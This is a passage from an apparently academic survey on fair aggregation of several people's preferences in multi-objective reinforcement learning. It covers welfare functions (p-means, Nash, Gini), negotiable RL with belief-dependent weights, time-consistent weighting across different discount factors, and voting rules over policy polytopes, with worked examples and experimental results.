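| B (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Under Gini welfare, B scores 4 whatever the weights. With a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off client and 0.3 on the other, A and C score 3. B scores highest when the weight on the worse-off client is above 0.6.

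The first three functions belong to one family, the p-means:

((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as p goes to −∞ it becomes egalitarian welfare. B is the best of the three policies for every p below about 0.76.

One way to understand p is as setting an exchange rate between people. Suppose that one person has a utility of 2 and another has 8. A small gain of one unit for the first person then justifies a loss to the second of up to

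(8/2)^(1 − p)

units. That is 1 unit at p = 1, 2 units at p = 0.5, 4 units under Nash welfare and 16 units at p = −1. Under egalitarian welfare there is no limit until the second person becomes the worse off. Under Gini welfare with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the rate is always about 2.3, whether the gap between the two people is large or tiny.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions for a fair welfare function. It should rise when anyone's utility rises, and it should be symmetric, so that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. It should also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement, as long as the transfer does not reverse the gap or leave it just as large. Utilitarian welfare fails the last condition, because a transfer leaves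 the average unchanged. Welfare measured only by the lowest utility fails the first, since it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally. A common remedy is to break ties by the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Gini welfare with positive, decreasing weights meets all the conditions, but it lets the utilities of unaffected people influence a choice. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two people can have utilities of either (1, 8) or (3, 3). If a third person has 0 either way, the equal option scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.1. If the third person has 10 either way, the unequal option scores higher, by 4.0 to 3.7. A p-mean never reverses a choice in this way, which is an argument for using p-means when an agent affects only some of the people it serves at a time.

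### Changing one person's scale

The earlier examples showed that sums depend on the unit of each person's utility and that minimums also depend on its zero. Nash welfare depends only on the zero, which a choice between two new policies, D and E, illustrates:

| First person's utilities | D | E | Utilitarian choice | Egalitarian choice | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (8, 4) | (3, 10) | E | D | D |
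| Doubled | (16, 4) | (6, 10) | D | E | D |
| Raised by 2 | (10, 4) | (5, 10) | E | E | E |

Doubling the first person's utilities doubles the product for both policies, from 32 and 30 to 64 and 60, so D still ranks higher. Adding 2 to those utilities instead changes the products to 40 and 50, which reverses the ranking, because a fixed addition is proportionally larger where the first person had less.

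Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem does not apply to Nash welfare because Nash welfare uses a meaningful zero for each person, though it needs no common unit. In bargaining, the zero is what someone gets if the negotiations fail. For a learning agent, it could be what each person would have if the agent did nothing. Designers rarely choose rewards with this zero in mind. When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not change what an ordinary agent does, but it can change what a Nash agent does. The usual penalty of −1 per step can also make a person's total negative, and the geometric mean is then no longer a sensible measure.

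If someone gets nothing under every available policy, every policy has a Nash welfare of 0, however much the others get, so maximising it doesn't favour any policy over another. Implementations often add a small constant to each person's total to avoid this, but the ranking of policies can then depend on the unit in which the totals are measured.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) uses a single aggregation theorem to derive both a weighted sum of expected utilities and Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities. Which rule follows depends on which representations of people's preferences count as comparable, so the dispute between the rules becomes one about what makes utilities comparable.

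### Training with a non-linear welfare function

Under SER, the problem is fairly tractable. The achievable average returns form a convex set, and the welfare functions above are concave, so a search can't get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. In small environments, an algorithm can efficiently find the policy that maximises the Nash welfare of average returns, although that policy may have to randomise.

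*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) adapts three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms to Gini welfare. Two of them improve a stochastic policy directly. At each update, they estimate everyone's expected return, sort people from worst off to best off, and take an ordinary learning step on a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the worst-off person. The weights change hands whenever the ranking changes. The third algorithm, a deep Q-network, predicts each person's return for each action and picks the action with the highest Gini welfare. It can't learn to randomise, and it optimises a lower bound on the intended score.

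Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms on the conservation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, on traffic lights at a four-way junction, and on bandwidth for 16 computers in a data centre. The adapted versions had higher Gini scores than the originals, as expected, since they trained on that score. They also produced less variation between species, roads or computers. The loss in average performance at the junction was limited. In the conservation test, however, the "utilities" were scaled population densities, so the fair balance between predator and prey depended on how the researchers had scaled them.

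A later study by Siddique and other colleagues, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trains one network to supply a fair policy for any Gini weights. The version with a memory of past rewards and the version with random actions generally had higher Gini welfare than the simpler version. The study also presents a proof that the convex coverage set always contains a best policy under Gini welfare, but this holds only if the agent may mix policies. Otherwise the best policy can lie outside the set, as B does with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

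Fan and colleagues chose ESR instead, so that the agent could not count as fair by neglecting a different person in every episode. They motivate their work with the same comparison of A and B, and they prove that maximising Nash welfare under ESR is hard even when nothing is random. The proof uses the problem of allocating indivisible items among people. Each item becomes a state, and each action gives the current item to one person, so a policy that maximises Nash welfare also gives the best allocation. Earlier work had shown that this allocation problem is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee results arbitrarily close to the optimum.

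Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, is therefore a heuristic. It stores a vector of expected future returns for every state and action, and at each step it does the following:

1. It adds what each person has received so far in the episode to the expected future returns for each available action.
2. It takes the action for which this total has the highest welfare, apart from occasional random exploration.
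3. It updates the stored vector towards the reward it observes plus the discounted vector of the next action that looks best for future welfare.

The first step matters because an agent without memory can do very badly. In one of their examples, one of n people randomly receives a point, and the agent must then give a point to everyone except one person. An agent that remembers who has a point can leave that person out, so everyone ends with exactly one point. An agent without memory leaves out the right person only one time in n. Otherwise, someone ends with nothing, so Nash welfare is 0.

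Fan and colleagues also try to prove that the stored values always converge, arguing that each update brings any two tables of values closer together. That step is wrong for non-linear welfare functions. For example, if two actions are worth (10, 1) and (1, 10), the product of the components is 10 for both, so a tiny change in one estimate can switch which action looks best and change each component of the vector used in the next update by about 9. The algorithm may still work well in practice, but the proof does not guarantee that it converges.

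Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare in both test environments. In the first, a taxi had to serve several routes fairly. A linear agent neglected some routes even with the best fixed weights. An agent that switched routes every 227 steps did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning, but finding that interval took a separate search. Learning slowed as the number of routes increased. In the second environment, the agent gathered gold, gems and swords. A linear agent tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems, while the Welfare Q-Learning agent gathered roughly the same mixture as before.

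*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives bounds on regret, the total welfare an agent loses while learning. For n people and episodes of H steps, the upper bound for Nash welfare contains the factor H^(n+1), and the lower bound contains (H/2)^n. Much of this growth with n probably comes from measuring welfare as the plain product of people's rewards, which can reach H^n if each person earns up to one point per step.

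### A short list of policies for every p

A designer who can't decide which p-mean to maximise could train one policy for each of many values of p, but *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* shows that a few policies often suffice. It defines a set of policies as an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p from −∞ to 1, at least one of them achieves at least a share α of the highest possible welfare for that p. With α = 0.9, choosing the best policy in the portfolio for any given p loses at most 10% of the highest possible welfare.

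The algorithm starts at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of people. For 12 people and α = 0.9, this is about −24. The p-mean is then so close to the minimum that the best policy for this p is also good enough for every lower p. The algorithm next searches for the highest value q at which it can still guarantee that this policy is good enough, trains a new policy for q, and repeats the process until p reaches 1.

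It doesn't have to check every value in between, because a p-mean never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's welfare at p is at least α times the best achievable welfare at some higher value q. Between p and q, the policy's own welfare is at least as high as at p, and the best achievable welfare is no higher than at q. The policy therefore achieves at least α times the best achievable welfare throughout the interval.

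The number of policies is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest reward possible in one step. The bound does not depend on the number of people, but it requires every reward to be positive, which excludes cases like A and C, where someone gets nothing.

The search can still require many rounds of training. A heuristic that needs less training works within a fixed training budget. It trains policies for a low p and for p = 1, then repeatedly trains one for the middle of the interval that seems least well covered. The researchers tested both methods on a taxi with four routes, on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on a health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that phones mothers with health information. The figures below give the lowest share of the best possible welfare achieved at any tested value of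 p, with the number of optimisation problems solved in brackets. The last column is an average for portfolios built from random values of p.

| Setting | Policies | Full algorithm | Heuristic | Random values of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 (2) | 0.885 (1) | 0.647 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 (43) | 0.921 (4) | 0.888 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 (2) | 0.938 (1) | 0.716 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 (69) | 0.990 (7) | 0.953 |
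| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 (44) | 0.92 (3) | 0.65 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 (144) | 0.92 (10) | 0.65 |

No portfolio needed more than ten policies. In all three settings, the algorithms chose from a finite set of policies trained beforehand, so "best possible" means best in that set. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm finds the exact optimum for each p. In the taxi environment, a portfolio of eight policies with a target of 0.9 reached only 0.87, probably because the training was imperfect.

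### Who chooses p?

Someone still has to decide which p is right, but a portfolio makes the decision easier because people can compare what a few policies would do instead of debating an exponent. It can also show whether the choice of p matters. In the health programme, a single policy achieved over 92% of the best possible welfare for every p tested, so a dispute about p would have had little effect on welfare as the p-means measure it.

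Policies with similar welfare can treat particular people very differently. In the ten-hour day, B alone is a 0.8-approximate portfolio, since it scores 4 at p = 1, where the best score is 5. Adding A makes the portfolio optimal for every p. The portfolio does not need C, because p-means are symmetric and so A and C always tie. But a decision-maker who saw only A and B would not know that an equally good policy favoured the second client. A useful portfolio should therefore also include policies that tie in welfare but benefit different people.

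The shares also depend on the utility scales. Adding 10 points to both clients' utilities would raise B's share of the best average from 80% to 93% (14/15) without changing the choice between the policies. Doubling one person's rewards can change which policies enter the portfolio, because Nash welfare is the only function in the family whose ranking of policies would stay the same. The family also excludes unequal weights, which a planner might want for people with greater needs or stronger claims.

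Whoever chooses from the list acts as the planner, and if several people choose together, they need a way to combine their rankings of the policies. In the health programme, the organisation's staff are meant to choose, not the mothers who receive the calls.

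## Can the weights between people stay fixed over time?

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities, but assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. An agent that makes many decisions in a row may serve people who disagree about what will happen, or who differ in how much they care about the future. If it applies the same weights at every step, its policy can be worse than another, even when both are judged at the start by those weights.

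### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

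A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum will not do this. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, everything to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and half to each if her weight is in between.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves what the robot has to do instead. Call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both people, when each judges by their own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that it always takes the action with the highest value of

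w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂]

Here Pⱼ(o) is the probability that person j assigned in advance to everything the agent has observed, given the agent's actions. Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is person j's expected utility according to their own beliefs. The agent therefore shifts weight towards the person who better predicted its observations.

Because the agent may randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the utilities the two people expect at the start. The proof relies on this sum being equal to the expected utility in a world where a single hidden coin toss, with odds w₁ to w₂, picks one person whose beliefs are correct and whose utility counts. As the agent makes observations, Bayes' rule changes the probability that the coin picked each person, and these probabilities are the shifting weights. If both people hold the same beliefs, observations don't change the probabilities,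 so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.3. If the cake is red, multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to sum to 1. A second red result with the same probabilities would make the weights 0.9 and 0.1. If the first cake is green, the weights become 0.125 and 0.875. Before seeing the cake, Alice expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69, and Bob expects the same for his. Both find the arrangement attractive because each expects to end up with more than half of the weight.

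In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tried this in a small grid world. One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that a fifth of moves slip in a random direction. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second person had given such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first person's relative weight had grown about sixfold.

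In the other version, where moves could slip, the first move slipped. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. The rule penalizes overconfidence heavily, since a person loses all influence if a single event they ruled out happens.

### Would people accept the bargain?

Each person expects to gain when they sign, but the loser may want to leave once the bet is settled. In the grid world, the second person's estimate of their future reward stayed high until the agent turned, and then dropped sharply. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the bargain works only if people remain willing to uphold it afterwards. A peer reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would agree to it at all, because they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody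 else.

The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Even ignoring Bob completely is Pareto-optimal, so Alice and Bob have to bargain over the weights, and Critch notes that the bargain should leave neither of them worse off than if they had refused to cooperate. He also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she should want to learn from him rather than bet against him.

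The cake example shows that people can still have an incentive to cheat under this rule. Another reviewer had hoped the rule would remove that incentive, since it rewards people whose description of the world is accurate. If Bob honestly reports a probability of 0.3 for red, he gets the whole cake when it is green and nothing when it is red, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 30 = 21. If he reports 0.5 instead, the weights after a red cake are about 0.64 for Alice and 0.36 for him. Because Alice's weight is below 2/3, the robot halves the red cake, and it still gives Bob all of a green one. His expected utility rises to 27, while Alice's falls from 27 to 18. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

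### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Even a bargain that everyone accepts may not be good for them. If the true probability of a red cake is p, the bet gives Alice 30p and Bob 30(1 − p) on average, for a total of 30. If the robot halves the cake instead, they get 20 each, for a total of 40. No value of p gives both of them more than 20 from the bet, so they both accept it only because at least one of them is wrong about p.

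In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) argues that society should not defer to a unanimous preference when people hold it for conflicting reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Economists have proposed narrower versions of the Pareto principle that exclude such cases. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues discuss two, and the cake bet fails both. No-betting Pareto requires that at least one probability, if everyone held it, would make the change an improvement for all of them. Unanimity Pareto requires that the change be an improvement for everyone according to each person's beliefs in turn.

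*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* restricts the Pareto principle to beliefs that society considers reasonable, and proves that this amounts to averaging people's beliefs and their utilities separately. An agent built this way would halve the cake. It could still learn who predicts well, because Bayes' rule gives the better predictor more influence over the averaged belief. But Alice would not get more cake for predicting accurately.

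Separate averaging has limits too. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that when people hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting their tastes, even if they all share the same range.

The right approach depends on why unanimity matters. Critch and Russell want rival states to share one powerful AI system rather than race to build their own. Each state will decide whether to join according to its own beliefs, so a system that ignored those beliefs might never be built. An agent that already runs a town's reservoir has less reason to change the residents' weights according to whose predictions come true, especially if it forecasts rain better than they do.

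### The procrastinator

Patience causes a similar problem even if everyone agrees on the facts. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent with two objectives, work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted returns, which gives these values:

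| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Even if the agent foresees that it will play from tomorrow, it still plays today, because working today is worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and playing is worth 1.

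Pitis derives a general impossibility from four axioms:

- The preferences of each person, and of the group, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- Those preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow onwards is the same as tomorrow's ranking.
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- The method accepts any combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

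No group preference satisfies all four axioms if it depends only on the current state and not on the history. The first and third axioms imply a weighted sum of individual values, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with weights w₁ and w₂. For two plans that differ only from tomorrow onward, D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the plans as the two people will value them tomorrow. Today's difference for the group is then w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Dynamic consistency requires this to equal γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂), where γ is the group's own discount factor. If only the first person cares which plan is chosen, D₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁, and by the same reasoning γ must equal γ₂ if only the second person cares. Both can hold only if the two people are equally patient.

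Most MORL algorithms avoid the problem by giving every objective the same discount factor. Pitis says earlier work on merging tasks assumed a shared discount factor without justifying it. Ecoffet and Lehman's voting method lets each moral theory have its own discount factor, so an agent using it could procrastinate in the same way.

### Weights that follow patience

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. If two people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the more patient person's weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per step. After five steps, this ratio is 1.8⁵, or about 19, times its initial value. If the two started with equal weights, the more patient person now has about 95% of the total.

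This stops the agent from procrastinating. On the second day, work has a weight of 0.9 and play 0.5. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works, as it had planned.

The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because a day of play counts for less the later it comes. The agent does not have to store its whole history, however. It adds one number per objective to the state and updates it at each step:

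yᵢ ← yᵢ × γᵢ/γ

It then multiplies each objective's starting weight by yᵢ. In the expanded state space the reward is Markovian again, so ordinary algorithms apply.

Economists had already found this rule. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, prove that a weighted sum is consistent over time only if each person's weight at time t is proportional to its starting value times that person's discount factor to the power t. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same rule from a model of people who save and consume together, building on work from 1984.

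Millner and Heal were answering Jackson and Yariv (2011), who argued in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that any efficient way of combining different discount factors is either dictatorial or inconsistent over time. They had also presented the result, in *Collective Time Preferences*, at a 2010 workshop on computational social choice. In Jackson and Yariv's example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. With equal weights, 10 units each today are worth 20 in total and 15 units each tomorrow are worth 19.5, so the couple takes the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the couple prefers to wait for the 15.

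Millner and Heal reply that this reversal need not be inconsistent, because three properties are involved:

- Time consistency: the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow.
- Time invariance: preferences about the future are the same on every date.
- Stationarity: delaying two options equally does not change how one ranks them today.

Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. A group whose members have different discount factors cannot have stationary preferences unless one member dictates, so it has to give up consistency or invariance. Fixed weights preserve invariance. Shifting the weights over time preserves consistency instead, so if Constantine and Patience do this, they still prefer to wait when the next day comes.

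The same distinction weakens Jackson and Yariv's laboratory evidence. When choosing on behalf of groups, three quarters of their subjects favoured the present, and under 2% were classed as time consistent. But no subject had to revisit a plan after part of it had been carried out, so the experiment tested stationarity rather than time consistency.

Two papers describe other ways to escape the impossibility. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) studies rewards that arrive on uncertain dates and finds that only a dictatorship works if the group must maximise expected discounted utility. If the group instead takes the certain date that each member finds as good as the uncertain one, and averages these dates, it can combine different discount rates and keep stationarity. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) describes work by Feng and Ke that changes the Pareto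 condition.

### Consistency or fairness to later generations

Millner and Heal argue for consistency when the same people are present throughout. In their example, twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves hers. A planner with fixed weights who returned ten years later would ignore the past and give Ada half of what Bertha had saved. Most people would find that unfair, since Ada has already had her share.

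The argument is weaker when the people change. A country with a large oil deposit has to decide in each generation how much to extract, and Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own preferences. Full consistency would bind them all to the first generation's plan. Pitis considers this a strong case against using dynamic consistency to set policy over long periods, and proposes "historical discounting" as a compromise:

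yᵢ ← η(yᵢ × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η)wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight that the current generation would choose and η is a number between 0 and 1. The first generation's plan binds everyone if η = 1, while each generation chooses its own weights if η = 0. For values in between, the influence of earlier generations fades gradually.

Pitis calculates how a change in tastes affects the procrastinator. Over the first ten steps, it shifts from wanting to play every day to wanting to play occasionally. The last column shows the value of the resulting behaviour from the standpoint of the first step.

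| η | Best behaviour | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first generation loses almost nothing, because it hardly cares what happens after 50 steps, and later generations still get the occasional play they want. The drawback is that the agent does not carry out the first generation's plan to the end. Because this is a small calculated example in which nobody is born or dies, it shows how the formula behaves but not whether the compromise is fair.

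The formula also depends on γ, the group's own discount factor, which Pitis leaves open as a moral question. Under full consistency, γ rescales all the weights equally, so it does not affect the agent's choices, but under historical discounting it can affect them greatly. Suppose the discount factors are again 0.9 and 0.5, with η = 0.9 and equal weights of 1 in every generation. If γ is 0.9, the patient person's weight stays at 1 and the other's falls towards 0.2, so the ratio levels off at 5. If γ is 0.7, the patient person's weight grows by at least 15% per step without limit, and the impatient person eventually has almost no influence, which is the outcome historical discounting was supposed to prevent.

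## Can people vote on policies?

Weighted sums need a common scale for people's utilities, and someone has to set the weights. A voting rule based on rankings needs no common scale and can treat everyone alike. An agent could therefore work out how each person ranks its policies and use a voting rule to choose one. The obstacle is the number of policies. An agent with k actions in each of m states has kᵐ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁸⁹ with six actions and 243 states, and infinitely many stochastic ones.

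### Ranks as shares of volume

Alamdari and colleagues represent policies as points in a geometric shape instead of listing them. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which here is the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair. The shares can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. (With discounting, the last condition also involves the starting states.) These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Each point in the polytope corresponds to a policy. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is that pair's share divided by the state's total share.

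Because expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, the policies that are equally good for someone lie on a flat slice through the polytope. The rank that person i gives to policy π is

volume of the policies that are worth no more than π to person i / volume of the whole polytope

This is also the probability that π is at least as good for that person as a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope. Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't move the slices, so the ranks don't change.

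The ten-hour day involves a single decision, so its polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C, and the other points are lotteries over the three. Calculating the areas gives these ranks:

| Policy | First client's rank | Second client's rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| B (4, 4) | 40% | 40% | 0.80 |
| C (0, 10) | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 58% | 58% | 1.17 |

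Tripling the first client's utilities changes none of these numbers, although it made A the winner under a plain sum. The ranks also depend on how good B is for each client compared with A and C, because the clients rank lotteries as well as A, B and C. If B were worth (9, 9), both clients would rank it at 90%, although their ballots on A, B and C would stay the same. As under SER, the coin flip counts as five hours for each client.

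### Vetoes and guaranteed ranks

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981, based on the idea that any x% of the voters should be able to veto x% of the alternatives. When the alternatives are policies, a coalition with a share s of the people can block a policy if there is a set of other policies that all its members prefer to it, and that set fills more than 1 − s of the polytope. For example, a coalition of 60% has to agree on a set that fills more than 40%. The core contains the policies that no coalition can block.

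Each client in the ten-hour day is half of the electorate, so either one can block a policy by preferring more than half of the triangle to it. This rules out A and C, because the client who gets no hours under either policy prefers almost the whole triangle to it. It also rules out B, because each client prefers 60% of the triangle to it. The only policies left are lotteries between A and C that give each client between about 4.5 and 5.5 hours on average.

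The algorithm finds a policy in the core by having people take turns cutting away the part of the remaining polytope that is worst for them. Each of the n people removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, so some policies always remain. The algorithm rescales each person's returns to run from 0 to 1 and picks the remaining policy with the highest sum. It runs in polynomial time because efficient randomised methods can estimate the volume of a polytope. The order of the turns affects the result. In the ten-hour day example, whichever client cuts last gets about 5.5 hours.

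Quantile fairness comes from work on dividing indivisible items. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone gives it a rank of at least q. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of people with any preferences, some policy achieves q = 1/e, or about 37%. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies exactly as good as the centroid form such a cut, so everyone gives the centroid a rank of at least 1/e.

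With ℓ pairs of state and action, the guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), which is 44% for ℓ = 3 and approaches 1/e as ℓ grows. No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose that there are ℓ actions in a single state, and that each of ℓ people hates a different action. The agent must take at least one of the actions with a probability of 1/ℓ or more, and the person who hates that action can't rank the policy above the guarantee. (Alamdari and colleagues' own example has people who each want a different action, but equal shares then give everyone a higher rank, about 63% when ℓ is large.)

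The centroid does not depend on what people want, so a much better policy may exist. The max-quantile rule finds the highest quantile q that one policy can give everyone. For each q it tries, it computes the return each person needs to reach that quantile and uses linear programming to check whether one policy can provide all of these returns. A binary search over q finds the maximum in polynomial time, given accurate volumes. In the ten-hour day example, the rule selects the coin flip.

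### Approval, plurality and Borda

Voting rules also carry over to volumes, but some become hard to compute:

| Rule | Selects the policy with | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | the most people who consider it optimal | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Approval with a threshold of 1/e or less | the most people who rank it at or above the threshold | efficient, since one policy satisfies everyone |
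| Approval with a threshold above 7/8 | the same | NP-hard |
| Borda | the highest sum of ranks | open |

The hardness results don't cover approval thresholds between 1/e and 7/8.

Plurality is hard to compute when people vote on policies, even though counting first choices is easy in an ordinary election. Suppose that each state is a dispute between two people, with one action in favour of each. A policy can be optimal for both only if there are no disputes between them. Finding the policy that is optimal for the most people then means finding the largest group with no disputes between its members. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

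The Borda score is hard to optimise because the rank a person gives a policy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as their return increases. If the best policy puts everyone on the upper, flattening part of this curve, convex optimisation can find it efficiently. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. The max-quantile policy is a fallback, because a policy that everyone ranks at q or higher earns at least a share q of the highest possible Borda score.

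In practice, they use mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Approval needs one yes-or-no variable per person to record whether that person approves. Borda needs several per person, one for each level of return. Solvers often handle such problems quickly, but the worst case can take exponential time.

The rules differ most clearly when groups differ in size. If 60% of people want action a and 40% want action b, Borda and plurality choose the policy that always takes action a. Max-quantile chooses the policy that takes each action half of the time, even if the split were 99% to 1%. The proportional veto core contains only the policy that takes action a 60% of the time.

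### Monitoring warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that monitors five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 states. At each step the agent either does nothing or checks one warehouse, which returns it to normal. An unchecked warehouse worsens by one stage with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. People lose points for incidents in the warehouses they care about.

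In one setting, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people each cared about a random subset of the warehouses. The scores below are averages over ten random instances. Both measures use returns rescaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
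| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both settings. Borda had higher Nash welfare with ten people, but the standard errors are about 0.025, so the difference may be due to chance.

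The comparison with the utilitarian and egalitarian rules is less informative. The researchers gave each person a random penalty scale between 0.25 and the number of people. These two rules optimised the unscaled returns, but the table reports the rescaled ones. An egalitarian rule that used the rescaled returns would, by definition, have left the worst-off person at least as well off as any other rule did. The experiment confirms that plain sums and minimums depend on scale, but it does not show that ranks are fairer than a sensible normalisation.

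The environment was also small, and the agent knew the transition probabilities and everyone's rewards in advance. Optimising a policy took under ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues expect to need better algorithms to handle more than a few thousand people, states or actions. They estimated the ranks by fitting a curve to the returns of 500,000 random policies, so the guarantees hold only to the extent that the curve is accurate.

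### Which policies should count?

A rank based on volume treats regions of the polytope with equal volume as equally important, and it is hard to see why they should be. The polytope's shape depends on how a programmer defined the actions. Suppose an agent has one state and two actions, a and b, and one person wants a while another wants b. Max-quantile chooses a 50% of the time. If the programmer lists b twice under different names, max-quantile chooses a only 29% of the time. Adding an action that nobody wants can have a similar effect. Suppose the programmer instead adds an action c, which is as bad as a for the second person. For the first person, c is worse than b by nine times as much as b is worse than a. Max-quantile then chooses a 24% of the time. The new action makes both a and b look good for the first person, much as the doomsday action made the other actions look good in the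 trolley experiments.

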